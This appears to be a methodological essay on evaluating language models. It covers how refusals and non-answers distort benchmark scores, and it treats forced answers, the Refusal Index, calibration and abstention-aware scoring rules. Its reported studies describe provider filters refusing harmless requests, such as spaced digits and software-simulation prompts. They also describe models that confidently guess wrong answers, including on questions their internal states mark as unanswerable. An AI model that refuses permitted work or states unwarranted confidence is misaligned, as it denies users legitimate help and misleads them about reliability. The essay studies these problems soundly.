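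It can be hard to tell which kind of missing data a refusal is. In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) simulated all three kinds in tables of right and wrong answers, with a row for each model and a column for each question. They class safety refusals, like network delays and rate limits, as missing completely at random because the cause is external. But a page later, they give questions that trigger a model's safety mechanisms as an example of data missing not at random.

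Non-answers are usually better described as missing not at random. A safety filter may be separate from the model, but it responds to the content of a request, and some subjects are harder than others, so the questions it blocks may be harder or easier than the rest. To simulate data missing not at random, Qu and colleagues picked some questions and hid every wrong answer to them. Dropping the missing answers would give every model a perfect score on those questions.

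### What the answers show without any assumption

An experimenter can give a range for the score without assuming anything about the 30 non-answers. The score is 59% if all 30 would have been wrong and 89% if all would have been right. In general, it lies between c and c + r, where c is overall accuracy and r is the non-answer rate.

A test of 10,000 similar questions would have much less sampling error, but this range would still be 59% to 89%.

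The range is sometimes enough to rank two models. If another model answers every question and scores 55%, it is worse than this one no matter how many of the non-answers would have been correct. If it scores 70%, the ranking depends on that number.

Dropping the non-answers gives the same score as assuming the model would have got 84% of the declined questions right. That is hard to believe, because it was right on only half of the hard questions it answered. If we assume it would have got at most 50% of the declined questions right, the range of possible scores narrows to between 59% and 74%.

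For numerical predictions, the range of possible scores may have no upper limit, because a missing prediction could be wrong by any amount. The range is finite only when the possible answers are limited. Probabilities, for example, must lie between 0 and 1, so if 70 replies average 0.10 and 30 are missing, the average of all 100 lies between 0.07 and 0.37.

### Refusals that change a ranking

These choices had a large effect on a new benchmark in October 2026. *GLOBEBENCH* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 20 models can predict what a piece of software, such as a database or a game, will return after a given action. The provider's filter refused 3,696 requests to four Claude models, citing rules on cyberattacks in more than 99% of cases. The other 16 models had no refusals.

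Saban and colleagues count refusals as failures, because a simulator that returns nothing can't be used to train another model. They also report what the four models would score without them. The ranks in this table follow from the published scores:

| Model | Requests refused | Score with refusals as failures | Score with refusals dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41% | 26.35% (3rd) | 44.93% (2nd) |
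| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41% | 21.63% (10th) | 36.62% (5th) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 15.93% (13th) | 44.22% (3rd) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80% | 7.29% (18th) | 36.84% (4th) |

Dropping refusals moves Claude Fable 5 up 14 places and puts Opus 5 ahead of Fable 5.1. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, a non-answer rate of only about 2% moved GPT-4o by a few places. Sampling error is small compared with these changes. The widest 95% confidence interval for any model spans about five percentage points, while the treatment of refusals changes Opus 5.5's score by nearly 19.

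Saban and colleagues warn against comparing the scores in the last column across models, because each score depends on which questions the model answered. The filter blocked 71% of Fable 5.1's code questions but only 3% of its questions about games, the category in which the 20 models did best overall. Games made up 34% of Fable 5.1's remaining questions, compared with 20% of the full benchmark.

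Dropping refusals also favoured some Claude models over others. The models passed 11% of questions whose answer depended on something more than 40 steps earlier, compared with 42% of the rest. The filter refused 73% of these harder questions sent to Opus 5 and 41% of the rest, so dropping refusals removes many of its hardest questions. For Fable 5.1, it refused 41% of both. This may partly explain why Opus 5 overtakes Fable 5.1 when refusals are dropped.

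Counting refusals as failures makes sense for someone choosing a simulator, but it reveals little about what the models could do without the filter. If we assume nothing about the refused questions, Opus 5.5's score could be anywhere from 26% to 68%, a range that includes the 49.57% scored by the top model, GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5's range, 7% to 88%, is almost uninformative. A fairer comparison would use only questions that every model answered, but Fable 5 answered at most 323 of the 1,632, and those would be a narrow selection.

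Some findings don't depend on how refusals are treated. Saban and colleagues compared long and short questions that tested the same skill, then repeated the comparison without the four models that refused. Models scored 25.1 percentage points lower on the long questions with those four included and 26.7 points lower without them. When the researchers compared questions produced by the same generating program, they found no clear gap with or without the four models. Repeating the analysis this way is more useful than adjusting the four scores, because it tests whether a conclusion holds without those models.

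### Non-answers that follow the experiment's conditions

A comparison between conditions can go wrong even when all the replies come from one model. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) audited Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 with harmless requests, each containing a forty-digit number with a space after every digit. The requests combined ten sentence openings with nine numbers that differed only in the final digit, and the plan was to collect 50 replies to each of the 90 combinations.

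The provider's filter refused 3,875 of the 8,840 requests, or 44%. When the prompt gave the same digits without spaces, the filter refused none of 2,304 requests. That run left out the two openings with the most refusals, but this can't account for the whole difference, because the filter refused 37% of requests in another run that used the same eight openings with a different spaced number.

The number of refusals also varied with the final digit, from 78 to 177 in the first round. After retries, the combinations had between 1 and 65 replies each. The audit compared replies across final digits, so uneven refusals could have created a difference or hidden one. Desyatirikov had decided in advance that the result would count only if refusals weren't concentrated on particular numbers. The main test statistic passed its threshold, but the refusal condition wasn't met, so the result was inconclusive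 under the plan.

If only the request triggered the filter, the surviving replies to each combination are a fair sample of what the model would have said, but they may not be if the reply could also trigger it. The run without spaces suggests that the request was the trigger, because the model gave the same kinds of answer there without being blocked. But refused requests returned no text, so Desyatirikov couldn't confirm this.

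Several rechecks supported the original result. The pattern held in the 73 combinations where the filter refused less than 30% of requests. Desyatirikov also drew 22 replies at random from each combination for the eight better-covered openings, and repeated this 100 times. The effect size stayed similar, but the main statistic passed its threshold in only 51 of the draws. In November, two other Claude models showed a similar pattern. This is stronger evidence than the rechecks because no replies were lost to refusals.

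Another approach is to exclude models that fail to answer too often. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the materials from four political psychology experiments in which people read different information about a policy and then rate their support for it on a numerical scale. Models often gave no rating, and in most of these cases, how often this happened depended on which version of the information they had read. Pate and colleagues dropped a model from an analysis if more than 10% of the expected replies were missing from any condition.

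Only three of the ten models gave enough replies for all four experiments, and two of the experiments were left with four models each. The rule keeps uneven numbers of missing replies from distorting each comparison, but it also means the conclusions apply only to models that readily answer political questions. Pate and colleagues call the missing replies "opting out", but the main study's limit of 2,000 tokens may have cut some replies short. In early tests with a limit of 1,000 tokens, the reasoning models often failed to respond.

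Even a low non-answer rate can remove a lot of data when each score combines several answers. In *The Illusion of Debiasing* by Feng, Fang and Evans (2026), Llama 3.1 8B filled in a 100-item personality questionnaire 15 times as a baseline and refused 37 of the 1,500 items. Feng and colleagues left those items blank instead of estimating them, and required at least 14 valid answers out of 16 for each personality trait. Five of the 15 questionnaires didn't meet this requirement and were excluded, so a 2.5% refusal rate removed a third of the baseline. The main pattern held when Feng and colleagues left out individual baseline questionnaires, but that check can't show what the five excluded ones would have added.

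### When the non-answers are the result

Dropping non-answers can remove the difference an experimenter is looking for. Tests for bias often remove refusals and then score the remaining text for signs of prejudice. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) argue in *Refusal Is Not Scored* that this hides unequal treatment when a model refuses requests about one group more often than another.

They gave three small open models matching prompts about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. One set asked how the model would feel about situations such as renting a room to the person, and the other asked what action to take. Two of the models never refused. Llama 3.1 8B refused as follows:

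| Prompts | North Korean | American | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings about a situation | 43 of 60 | 20 of 60 | 2.15 |
| Action to take | 58 of 60 | 33 of 60 | 1.76 |

Kashif and colleagues scored the replies with and without the refusals, using seven bias-detection tools: two word lists, a classifier trained to detect toxic comments, and four language models acting as judges. Including the refusals didn't reveal the gap. On the first set of prompts, the judge based on Llama flagged replies about North Koreans 2.38 times as often as replies about Americans when refusals were left out. The ratio fell to 2.03 when they were included, because the judge rated most refusals as unbiased. Counting the refusals therefore made the model appear to treat North Koreans better, even though it refused more often for them.

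Only one word list, HurtLex, showed a larger disparity when refusals were included, because the program split "can't" into "can" and "t", and HurtLex contains "can". Without that entry, the increase disappeared.

The original filter also missed twenty of Llama's refusals about North Koreans because they used a curly apostrophe in "can't". Counting those as ordinary replies would have lowered the second ratio in the table from 1.76 to 1.15.

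The gap comes from one small model, so it is weak evidence of how common such gaps are. But any tool that scores one reply at a time will fail to detect that a model refuses one group more often than another, however accurately it scores each reply. Kashif and colleagues therefore recommend reporting each group's refusal rate next to the bias score for the remaining replies. They also suggest a separate category for replies that open with a disclaimer and then answer.

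Reports of accuracy tests also need a breakdown by question type, because scoring the whole test twice, once with non-answers dropped and once with them counted as wrong, doesn't show which questions the model declined.

### What to report

For the 100-question test, a small table would be enough (figures are averages over many runs):

| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 60 | 40 | 100 |
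| Non-answer rate, first attempt | 0% | 75% | 30% |
| Unanswered after five attempts | 0% | 24% | 9% |
| Requests sent | 60 | 122 | 182 |
| Overall accuracy, first attempt | 90% | 13% | 59% |
| Overall accuracy, up to five attempts | 90% | 38% | 69% |
| Accuracy on answered questions, first attempt | 90% | 50% | 84% |
| Accuracy on answered questions, up to five attempts | 90% | 50% | 77% |

In the last two rows, resampling lowers accuracy on answered questions from 84% to 77% because the mix of easy and hard questions changes. Accuracy on each type stays the same. Without separate columns for easy and hard questions, the drop could be mistaken for a sign that the later answers were worse.

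A report should also state the retry cap and separate abstentions, refusals and malformed output. If space allows only two scores, the most useful are overall accuracy on the first attempt and accuracy on answered questions. A reader can use these with the non-answer rate to work out the full range of possible scores.

A report should note when retries used different settings from the first attempt. Saban and colleagues ran 628 retries with less reasoning than the original requests, and none produced a passing answer. Replacing a non-answer with a wrong answer leaves accuracy over all questions unchanged but lowers accuracy on answered questions. Saban and colleagues released the models' replies, so anyone who disagrees with how they treated refusals can compute another score.

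Finally, the experimenter should choose the main score before seeing the results, as Desyatirikov did with the condition on refusals. The same replies can score 59% or 84%, and an experimenter who chose afterwards could easily find a reason to prefer the more convenient figure.

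## Whether a forced answer misstates the model's confidence

Suppose a model declines the numerical question from the first section, then replies "14" when the experimenter tells it to give a number. How much this reply misstates the model's confidence depends on how a reader interprets it.

A forced answer at least shows how the model responds under an instruction that requires an answer, which is enough for someone who will always use that instruction.

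Readers may also take forced answers to show how often the model would give each valid answer when it answers the original prompt. Resampling measures this directly, but changing the instruction measures it only if the new wording doesn't affect which answer the model is most likely to give.

The strongest claim would be that the model internally favoured 14 all along but declined to give it. Replies alone can't establish this, because models that would behave differently when forced can produce identical counts of answers and declines, as the example of clear and unclear reasoning traces showed.

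### How a question declined nine times in ten becomes unanimous

Suppose the model declines the numerical question 90% of the time and answers "14" the other 10%. An experimenter wants ten answers, to measure confidence by their agreement, and resamples without a limit until they have them. This takes about 100 requests, about 90 of which the model declines. The results file then contains ten answers, all "14", and anyone who treats agreement as confidence will conclude that the model is certain.

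A retry cap doesn't solve the problem. With up to five attempts for each answer, about six of the ten places stay blank and the other four contain "14". If the analysis drops the blanks, agreement is still 100%.

The 10% measures how often the model answers when it is allowed to decline, so it isn't the model's confidence in 14 either. A model could assign a fairly high probability to 14 and still decline because it tends to decline such questions. Both figures belong in the results, since together they show how often the model declines and how often its answers agree.

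Agreement among a model's repeated answers can be misleading even when the model never declines. *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025), from the AI company Kensho, describes a bag with 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, from which someone draws a marble without looking. GPT-4o put 99.7% of its probability on "red". Ten samples would therefore all be "red" about 97% of the time, but the drawn marble would be red only about half the time. "Red" is still the best single guess, but the agreement implies too much confidence in it. In a later test of 10,000 examples, GPT-5.2 always chose the colour with more marbles.

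### The two-pass evaluation

Pan and colleagues use forced answers to test whether a model declines the right questions. Their method needs two passes:

1. Ask every question with a prompt that allows the model to decline. Label each reply correct, wrong or declined.
2. Ask the declined questions again with a prompt that requires an answer, and label the new replies correct or wrong.

Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions in the first pass and gets 280 of them wrong. It declines the other 300 and gets 240 of those wrong when forced to answer.

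| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined, then forced | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Answered at once | 280 | 420 | 700 |
| Total | 520 | 480 | 1,000 |

The model's forced answers are wrong 80% of the time and the answers it gives voluntarily 40%, so it tends to decline questions it would get wrong. Pan and colleagues summarise this tendency with the Refusal Index, the rank correlation between the probability that the model declines a question and the probability that it answers the question wrongly. The index is 1 if the two probabilities put the questions in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite.

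One pass shows only whether the model declined a question, not how likely it was to decline. Pan and colleagues therefore estimate the correlation with a Gaussian copula, which models how two quantities vary together without assuming how each is distributed on its own. It gives each question two hidden scores, one for the tendency to decline and one for the tendency to be wrong. Both scores follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and their correlation is ρ. The model declines if the first score is above a threshold τ_R, and its answer is wrong if the second is above τ_W.

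The totals in the table fix the thresholds. If Φ⁻¹ is the function that converts a share of the bell curve into a position on it, then

τ_R = Φ⁻¹(1 − 0.30) ≈ 0.52 and τ_W = Φ⁻¹(1 − 0.52) ≈ −0.05.

What remains is to find the ρ that best explains the four counts. If the scores were unrelated, 0.30 × 0.52 = 15.6% of the questions would be both declined and wrong. The table has 24%, and the copula gives that share when ρ is about 0.59. A standard formula converts this latent correlation into a rank correlation:

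Refusal Index = (6/π) · arcsin(ρ/2) ≈ 0.57.

The forced answers add information that the first pass can't supply. If only 120 of the 300 forced answers had been wrong, the first-pass results would be the same, with 42% overall accuracy and 60% accuracy on answered questions. But the forced answers would be wrong 40% of the time, as often as the others, and the index would be 0, meaning that the model was equally likely to decline whether or not it would be right.

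At the other extreme, the index would be 1 if all 300 forced answers were wrong, even though the model also gave 280 wrong answers without being forced. A high index means that a model declines the questions it is most likely to get wrong, but it may still decline too few.

Pan and colleagues tested the Gaussian copula against three alternatives and report that it fitted best on average. This is weak support for the copula's assumptions. Once the totals are fixed, one number determines the rest of a table like the one above, so the Gaussian copula can match any such table exactly by adjusting its single parameter, whether or not its assumptions hold.

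The hidden scores also leave out the randomness of sampling. Pan and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, so a model might decline a question on one run and answer it on the next. This noise tends to pull the estimate towards zero.

### Results for sixteen models

The main test set was SimpleQA, which contains 4,326 short factual questions with one agreed answer each. All 16 models had a positive index, from 0.12 to 0.52. A selection:

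| Model | Declined | Accuracy on answered questions | Refusal Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 58% | 0.52 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 93% | 37% | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 74% | 20% | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50% | 32% | 0.42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 32% | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6% | 36% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 41% | 14% | 0.12 |

DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were equally accurate on the questions they answered, but the questions DeepSeek declined more closely matched those it would have gotten wrong. A model's developer mattered more than its size or accuracy. Accuracy explained only about a quarter of the variation in the index, and the two Claude models scored highest. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking may not hold for their successors.

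One of the 16 results contains an error. Gemma 3 12B has an index of 0.25, which is outside its 95% confidence interval of −0.07 to 0.19.

Pan and colleagues also used PreciseWikiQA, which asks about facts from Wikipedia, and three datasets that supply a misleading or unhelpful text with each question. Five models had these average scores:

| Test | Average index |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia facts | 0.48 |
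| Text supports a false claim | 0.56 |
| Texts contradict each other | 0.24 |
| Text lacks the answer | 0.32 |

The last two datasets have no correct answers to score, so the researchers mixed each with an equal number of Wikipedia questions. The lower scores suggest that declining is a less reliable sign of error when the prompt contains unhelpful text, but they were measured on the whole mixture, not on the difficult half alone.

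The index changed little when Pan and colleagues encouraged models to decline more or less often. They tested four versions of the first prompt on five models. Relative to its average, the index varied by 9% across the prompts, compared with 19% for accuracy on answered questions and 31% for overall accuracy. The index also agreed well with the results of asking each question 100 times and counting the declines.

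The index ranked the models less consistently than overall accuracy did. Across eight test settings, the index scored 0.47 for consistency and accuracy scored 0.87, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and random rankings score 0.25. The index did best only after the researchers statistically removed the influence of accuracy and of how often each model declined.

### What the second prompt changes

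The Refusal Index compares answers given under different prompts. The first-pass prompts let the model return "UNANSWERED", and most include worked examples that do so. The second-pass prompt tells the model to always answer, and all of its worked examples have answers. If this change in prompt itself makes the model less accurate, the extra errors will look like evidence that the model was right to decline.

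Suppose the new wording caused 30 of the 240 wrong answers in the example above, and the model would have got those questions right if it had answered under the first prompt. With 210 wrong answers instead of 240, the index would be about 0.43 instead of 0.57. Pan and colleagues' check on the prompts, described earlier, can't rule this out, because it doesn't cover the declined questions.

A simple control is to use the prompt that forces an answer on some of the questions the model readily answered without it. If accuracy on them drops from 60% to 50%, the prompt probably also lowers accuracy on the questions the model declined.

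Declining again in the second pass can also inflate the index, because the reply counts as wrong. Pan and colleagues say that most models rarely do this. The effect would matter most for a model such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, which declined 93% of the questions in the first pass. Pan and colleagues also warn that the index may not apply to safety refusals.

### Answers without reasoning

Another way to force an answer is to make the model skip its reasoning. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues did this in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (July 2026) with Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a model trained to predict news events. They supplied an empty reasoning section and the opening of the answer, so the model had to answer immediately. The model hadn't declined these questions, so the results show how much an answer depends on reasoning, but not why a model declines.

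The forced answer matched the model's usual answer on 67% of the main test questions, and on 64% and 56% of the questions in two sets from another news source. The model's stated confidence was nearly the same with and without reasoning.

When the forced answer was wrong, the right one was usually missing from the model's candidate answers. Sarfati and colleagues take this as evidence of ignorance, because there was no right answer for further reasoning to select. In these cases, reasoning led the model to the right answer 4% of the time and to the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

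The spread of the candidates was informative. Sarfati and colleagues took the eight most probable answers to each question and measured how evenly the probability was divided among them. They then sorted the questions into thirds:

| Spread of candidate answers | Right without reasoning | Right with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 54% | 56% |
| Middle third | 35% | 39% |
| Highest third | 9% | 13% |

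The probabilities behind a forced answer can therefore provide a usable sign of doubt if the experimenter records them. The text alone would look equally definite in all three rows. Even in the lowest third, where the probabilities strongly favored one answer, the model was wrong almost half the time.

### Questions that models recognise as unanswerable

An unforced answer can also hide a problem that the model has detected. In Du and Hu's August 2026 tests with impossible prompts, models sometimes gave 0 as the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined, or answered True when asked to evaluate the Python expression `(1).startswith("1")`, which produces an error because numbers have no `startswith` method.

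Du and Hu examined the internal state of 11 open models just before each began its reply. A language model represents a prompt as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space. Du and Hu looked for a single direction in that space that separated impossible prompts from similar answerable ones. For a pair with one prompt of each kind, position along this direction identified the impossible one about 94% of the time on average. Even so, the models often didn't acknowledge the problem in their replies.

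This direction had almost nothing in common with the one that governs refusals of harmful requests. A model that readily refuses such requests may therefore still answer impossible questions.

To test whether the direction affects behaviour, Du and Hu shifted each model's internal state along it while the model wrote. In Mistral-7B, this increased the share of answerable prompts that the model treated as invalid by 33 to 35 percentage points more than a random shift did. Among impossible prompts whose flaws the model had previously acknowledged, a shift the other way increased the share it answered by 38 to 44 points. The effect was less consistent in the other three models tested this way.

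Here "recognise" means only that the information is present and easy to extract. The clearest results concern formal rules in mathematics and code. When the question was about a passage that lacked the answer, the shifts had weaker effects or the researchers couldn't measure them reliably. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that models trained to reason at length also distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones internally but fail to abstain.

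A model can also give a wrong answer when its internal state contains the information needed for the right one. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked seven small open models which of two numbers was larger when one was in scientific notation, as in 5.7 × 10² and 580. The models answered correctly 50% to 70% of the time. A probe, a small program trained to read a model's internal state, picked the larger number more than 90% of the time in every model. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always answered with the second number, whether or not it was larger.

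The comparison favours the probe, since it learned from many labelled examples and each model got only one. Further training raised the models' own average accuracy to about 92%. Still, these models' answers were poor evidence of what their internal states contained. A forced "580" could come from a habit of choosing the second number, and ten identical replies wouldn't reveal that.

### Uncertainty in numerical answers

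For a numerical question, a range expresses confidence better than the probability that one number is exactly right. Experimenters can get a range from repeated samples, an interval the model states, or a probe. None of these methods measures how often the model declined to give a number.

*Repeated samples* are the simplest source. An experimenter who wants a 90% interval can collect 100 answers and take the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles. That range measures how much the model's answers vary, which depends partly on the temperature. With an 8-billion-parameter version of the forecasting model, Sarfati and colleagues found that the share of replies giving the most common answer fell from 66% at temperature 0.2 to 30% at 2.0. Accuracy stayed near 37% up to about 1.6, so agreement among replies at one temperature can't serve as a probability of being right.

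*Stated intervals* take less computation but tend to be too narrow. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked several small commercial models for order-of-magnitude estimates, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The models' 99% intervals contained the true answer only about 65% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's intervals were hardly more reliable when it was asked for 99% confidence than for 90%, containing the true answer 64% and 63% of the time, respectively.

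Epstein and colleagues suggest that the model may consider only a random slice of the plausible range each time and treat it as the whole. But the results would look much the same if the model ignored the requested percentage. The researchers propose asking for the interval many times and combining the low ends and the high ends separately.

Conformal prediction can correct the intervals using questions with known answers. The experimenter measures how far each true answer lies outside the model's interval, with a negative distance for answers inside it. With 99 such questions and a target coverage of 90%, the correction is the 90th smallest distance. If that distance is 2, an interval from 3 to 5 becomes 1 to 7. In Epstein and colleagues' tests, this correction brought coverage close to the target.

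The guarantee holds only if the new questions resemble the ones used to calculate the correction. An experimenter who used only questions the model answered readily can't rely on the guarantee for forced answers, which may be much less accurate. The calibration set should include forced answers too. With enough of them, the experimenter can calculate a separate correction for questions that the model first declined.

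*Probes* can estimate the range without sampling from the model each time. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (ICLR 2026), Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar gave Llama-2-7B series of numbers to continue. They drew 100 continuations of each series and trained a probe to predict the median and other percentiles of those samples from the model's internal state before it wrote any digits.

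On artificial series, the probe's 90% intervals contained about 91% of the model's samples. In a related test, a probe predicted the true next value about as accurately as the average of 20 to 25 samples. The intervals were less reliable on unfamiliar data. They contained 82% of the samples for collections of real data that were new to the probe, and 68% when it had trained only on artificial series.

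The interval figures describe the model's own samples rather than the true answer, so if the model is confidently wrong, an accurate probe will give a narrow range around the wrong number. The method also requires a new probe for each model and access to the model's internal state, which commercial providers generally don't offer.

Declines provide information that none of these ranges contains. Suppose 20 requests for a quantity bring 14 declines and six answers: 22, 22, 21, 22, 23 and 22. The range is 21 to 23, the same as if the model had never declined and had given those values in the same proportions. A probe trained only on such numbers would learn the same narrow range. No formula converts 14 declines into a wider range, but the experimenter can report the number of declines beside the range and check, on questions with known answers, whether the ranges miss the correct answer more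 often when the model declines more.

### Hidden knowledge and lost doubt

The best argument for forcing an answer is that some models decline questions they could answer. Claude 2.1 declined simple regression problems that its successor solved when given the same prompt. On logic problems that models had wrongly labelled "Unknown", 66% of forced answers were right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

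SimpleQA gives better evidence that models know answers they decline to give, because a blind guess at a name or a date is rarely right. Pan and colleagues' figures imply that Claude Sonnet 4, if forced to answer, would have got roughly a fifth of its declined questions right. Counting all of these as wrong would understate what it could recall.

The same figures also support the case against forcing. The model was right on 58% of the questions it answered without being forced, so its forced answers were about a third as reliable. In the invented example with 1,000 questions, forcing produces a complete set of answers that is 48% correct. Someone who sees only that set can't tell that the unforced answers are right 60% of the time and the forced ones 20%.

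The gap can be wider in a model trained to decline. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, Park, Cho and Lee (2026) trained a system to search for documents and answer from them, rewarding it for abstaining when the documents didn't contain the answer. With the small model Qwen3-8B, forced answers to the questions it had declined were right 10.9% of the time, compared with 53.8% for its answers to the other questions. Declining can become this informative, but an ordinary chat model hasn't had that training.

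*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that ordinary models decline because of doubt. The researchers gave four models, including GPT-4o, 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on SimpleQA. They first made the models choose one of four answers and recorded the probability of the chosen answer. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option for declining and a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

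The models tended to decline the questions on which their earlier confidence had been low. Confidence predicted whether they would decline far better than a question's difficulty, its topic or the availability of relevant information. Because the researchers measured confidence before they offered a way to decline, the option to decline can't have caused the low confidence.

Kumaran and colleagues also altered the internal state of one model, Gemma 3 27B. Shifting it towards a high-confidence pattern made the model decline less, and the opposite shift made it decline more. However, they defined high confidence partly by how little probability the model gave to declining, which weakens the evidence that confidence affects whether the model declines. A shift towards that pattern could reduce declining directly, without changing the model's confidence in its answer.

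Their first experiment suggests that a model's doubt can still be detected when it is forced to answer. The models had no way to decline, but the probabilities behind their choices still indicated which questions they would later decline. The researchers also separately asked each model how confident it was, and its reply helped predict which questions it would decline even after they accounted for the probabilities.

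Forcing can therefore recover right answers and hide uncertainty in the same test. In the example, the 60 recovered answers help show what the model can produce, but the other 240 are a problem for anyone who has to rely on each answer. Experimenters can serve both purposes by marking every forced answer, recording how many times the model declined before giving it, and keeping the token probabilities where the provider returns them. If some of the questions have known answers, the accuracy of the forced answers to those questions gives a more realistic level of confidence for the rest than the consistency of the model's eventual answers.

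## Scoring rules that let a model decline

Instead of forcing answers, an experimenter can make declining a scored choice. Suppose a right answer earns a points, a wrong one costs b points and declining earns nothing. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

p·a − (1 − p)·b.

This is more than zero when p > b/(a + b). That fraction is the threshold above which answering pays:

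| Reward for a right answer | Penalty for a wrong one | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 8 | 1 | 1/9 = 11% |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 = 50% |
| 1 | 4 | 4/5 = 80% |
| 1 | 8 | 8/9 = 89% |

Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right that the next output is 14. At 8 to 1 it should answer. At 1 to 4 it should decline, because an answer would score 0.7 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.5 points on average. The first row is plain accuracy, where a wrong answer scores the same as a blank, so even a 1% chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile.

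### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this incentive helps explain why models confidently state falsehoods. They compare a model that always admits when it is unsure with an otherwise identical model that guesses in those cases. The guessing model scores higher on any test that counts only right answers. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so over time they favour models that guess.

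Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its grading scale may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains errors. They therefore want to change the scoring of the main benchmarks. They expect that separate tests for false statements would have little influence while the main benchmarks reward guessing.

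An updated version, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compares two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA:

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Non-answers | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Right, when told never to abstain | 21.8% | 20.2% |

On plain accuracy, o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini, despite making almost four times as many errors. With one point deducted for each error, GPT-5-mini would score about −5 per 100 questions and o4-mini about −56. GPT-5-mini was more accurate when the prompt told both models to guess, so its lower accuracy in the first test was due to declining more often. When told to guess, it answered about 62 more questions per 100 than in the first test but got only about six more right.

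The argument proves that accuracy rewards guessing, but not that this reward is the main reason models guess. The Tülu 3 results described earlier offer some support for this explanation, because abstention fell after the training stage that rewards verifiable answers. But OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it declined most of these questions and therefore scored lower than o4-mini, so developers don't always base releases on accuracy scores.

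### Telling the model what an error costs

Some school and university entrance exams deduct points for wrong answers and tell candidates so. Kalai and colleagues propose scoring models the same way, with the rule stated in each prompt. The rule can either penalize wrong answers or give partial credit for declining. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and declining t, answering gives a higher expected score than declining when the chance of being right exceeds t. If declining earns 0 instead, a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer gives the same threshold. For a threshold of 75%, that penalty is 3 points (misprinted as 2 in the 2025 version of the paper).

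In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models declined more often as the stated threshold rose from 0% to 90%. But at 75% and 90%, all four scored lower than they would have by declining every question, so they still did not decline often enough.

The researchers also tested whether stating the scoring rule in the prompt would encourage developers to adopt a simple fix for false statements. The model answers twice, then declines if it judges the two answers inconsistent. When the prompt stated no rule, the fix lowered Gemini's accuracy from 71% to 61%, which would discourage a developer who cares about accuracy from using it. With the rule stated, the fix improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. At zero penalty, however, the researchers changed the fix so that the model picked the better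 of its two answers instead of declining. The improvement there comes from having a second answer to choose from, and does not show how declining affects the score.

### How far models adjust to the stakes

The most detailed results on different rewards and penalties come from older models. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, gave six models from 2024 multiple-choice questions with four options, and stated the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and declining. A later version of *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* reports how often three of them declined on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions:

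| Reward, penalty | Threshold | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| 8, 1 | 11% | 3% | 6% | 3% |
| 4, 1 | 20% | 4% | 6% | 5% |
| 1, 4 | 80% | 4% | 16% | 4% |
| 1, 8 | 89% | 6% | 22% | 5% |
| 0, 1 | 100% | 7% | 42% | 6% |

In the first three rows the models should never decline, because a blind guess is right 25% of the time. In the last row an answer can only lose points, yet GPT-4o and Gemini still answered more than 90% of the questions.

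The published scores show that GPT-4o declined far too rarely when a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost eight. Without the option of declining, it got about 50 of every 100 questions right and 48 wrong. Fifty points offset only six errors at eight points each. Even if it had declined only questions it would have got wrong, it would have had to decline about 42 to break even, but it declined six.

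The models could handle the same stakes in a control experiment with no exam question, where they chose whether to open one of four boxes, one of which held a prize. They declined at least 93% of the time when the penalty was high and at most 8% when it was low. The researchers read 100 replies from each experiment and found that the models had calculated expected values in 95 of the box replies but only four of the exam replies. In another exam reply, a model was 95% confident but declined because the penalty looked large. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8, so at that confidence answering would have earned 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55 points on average.

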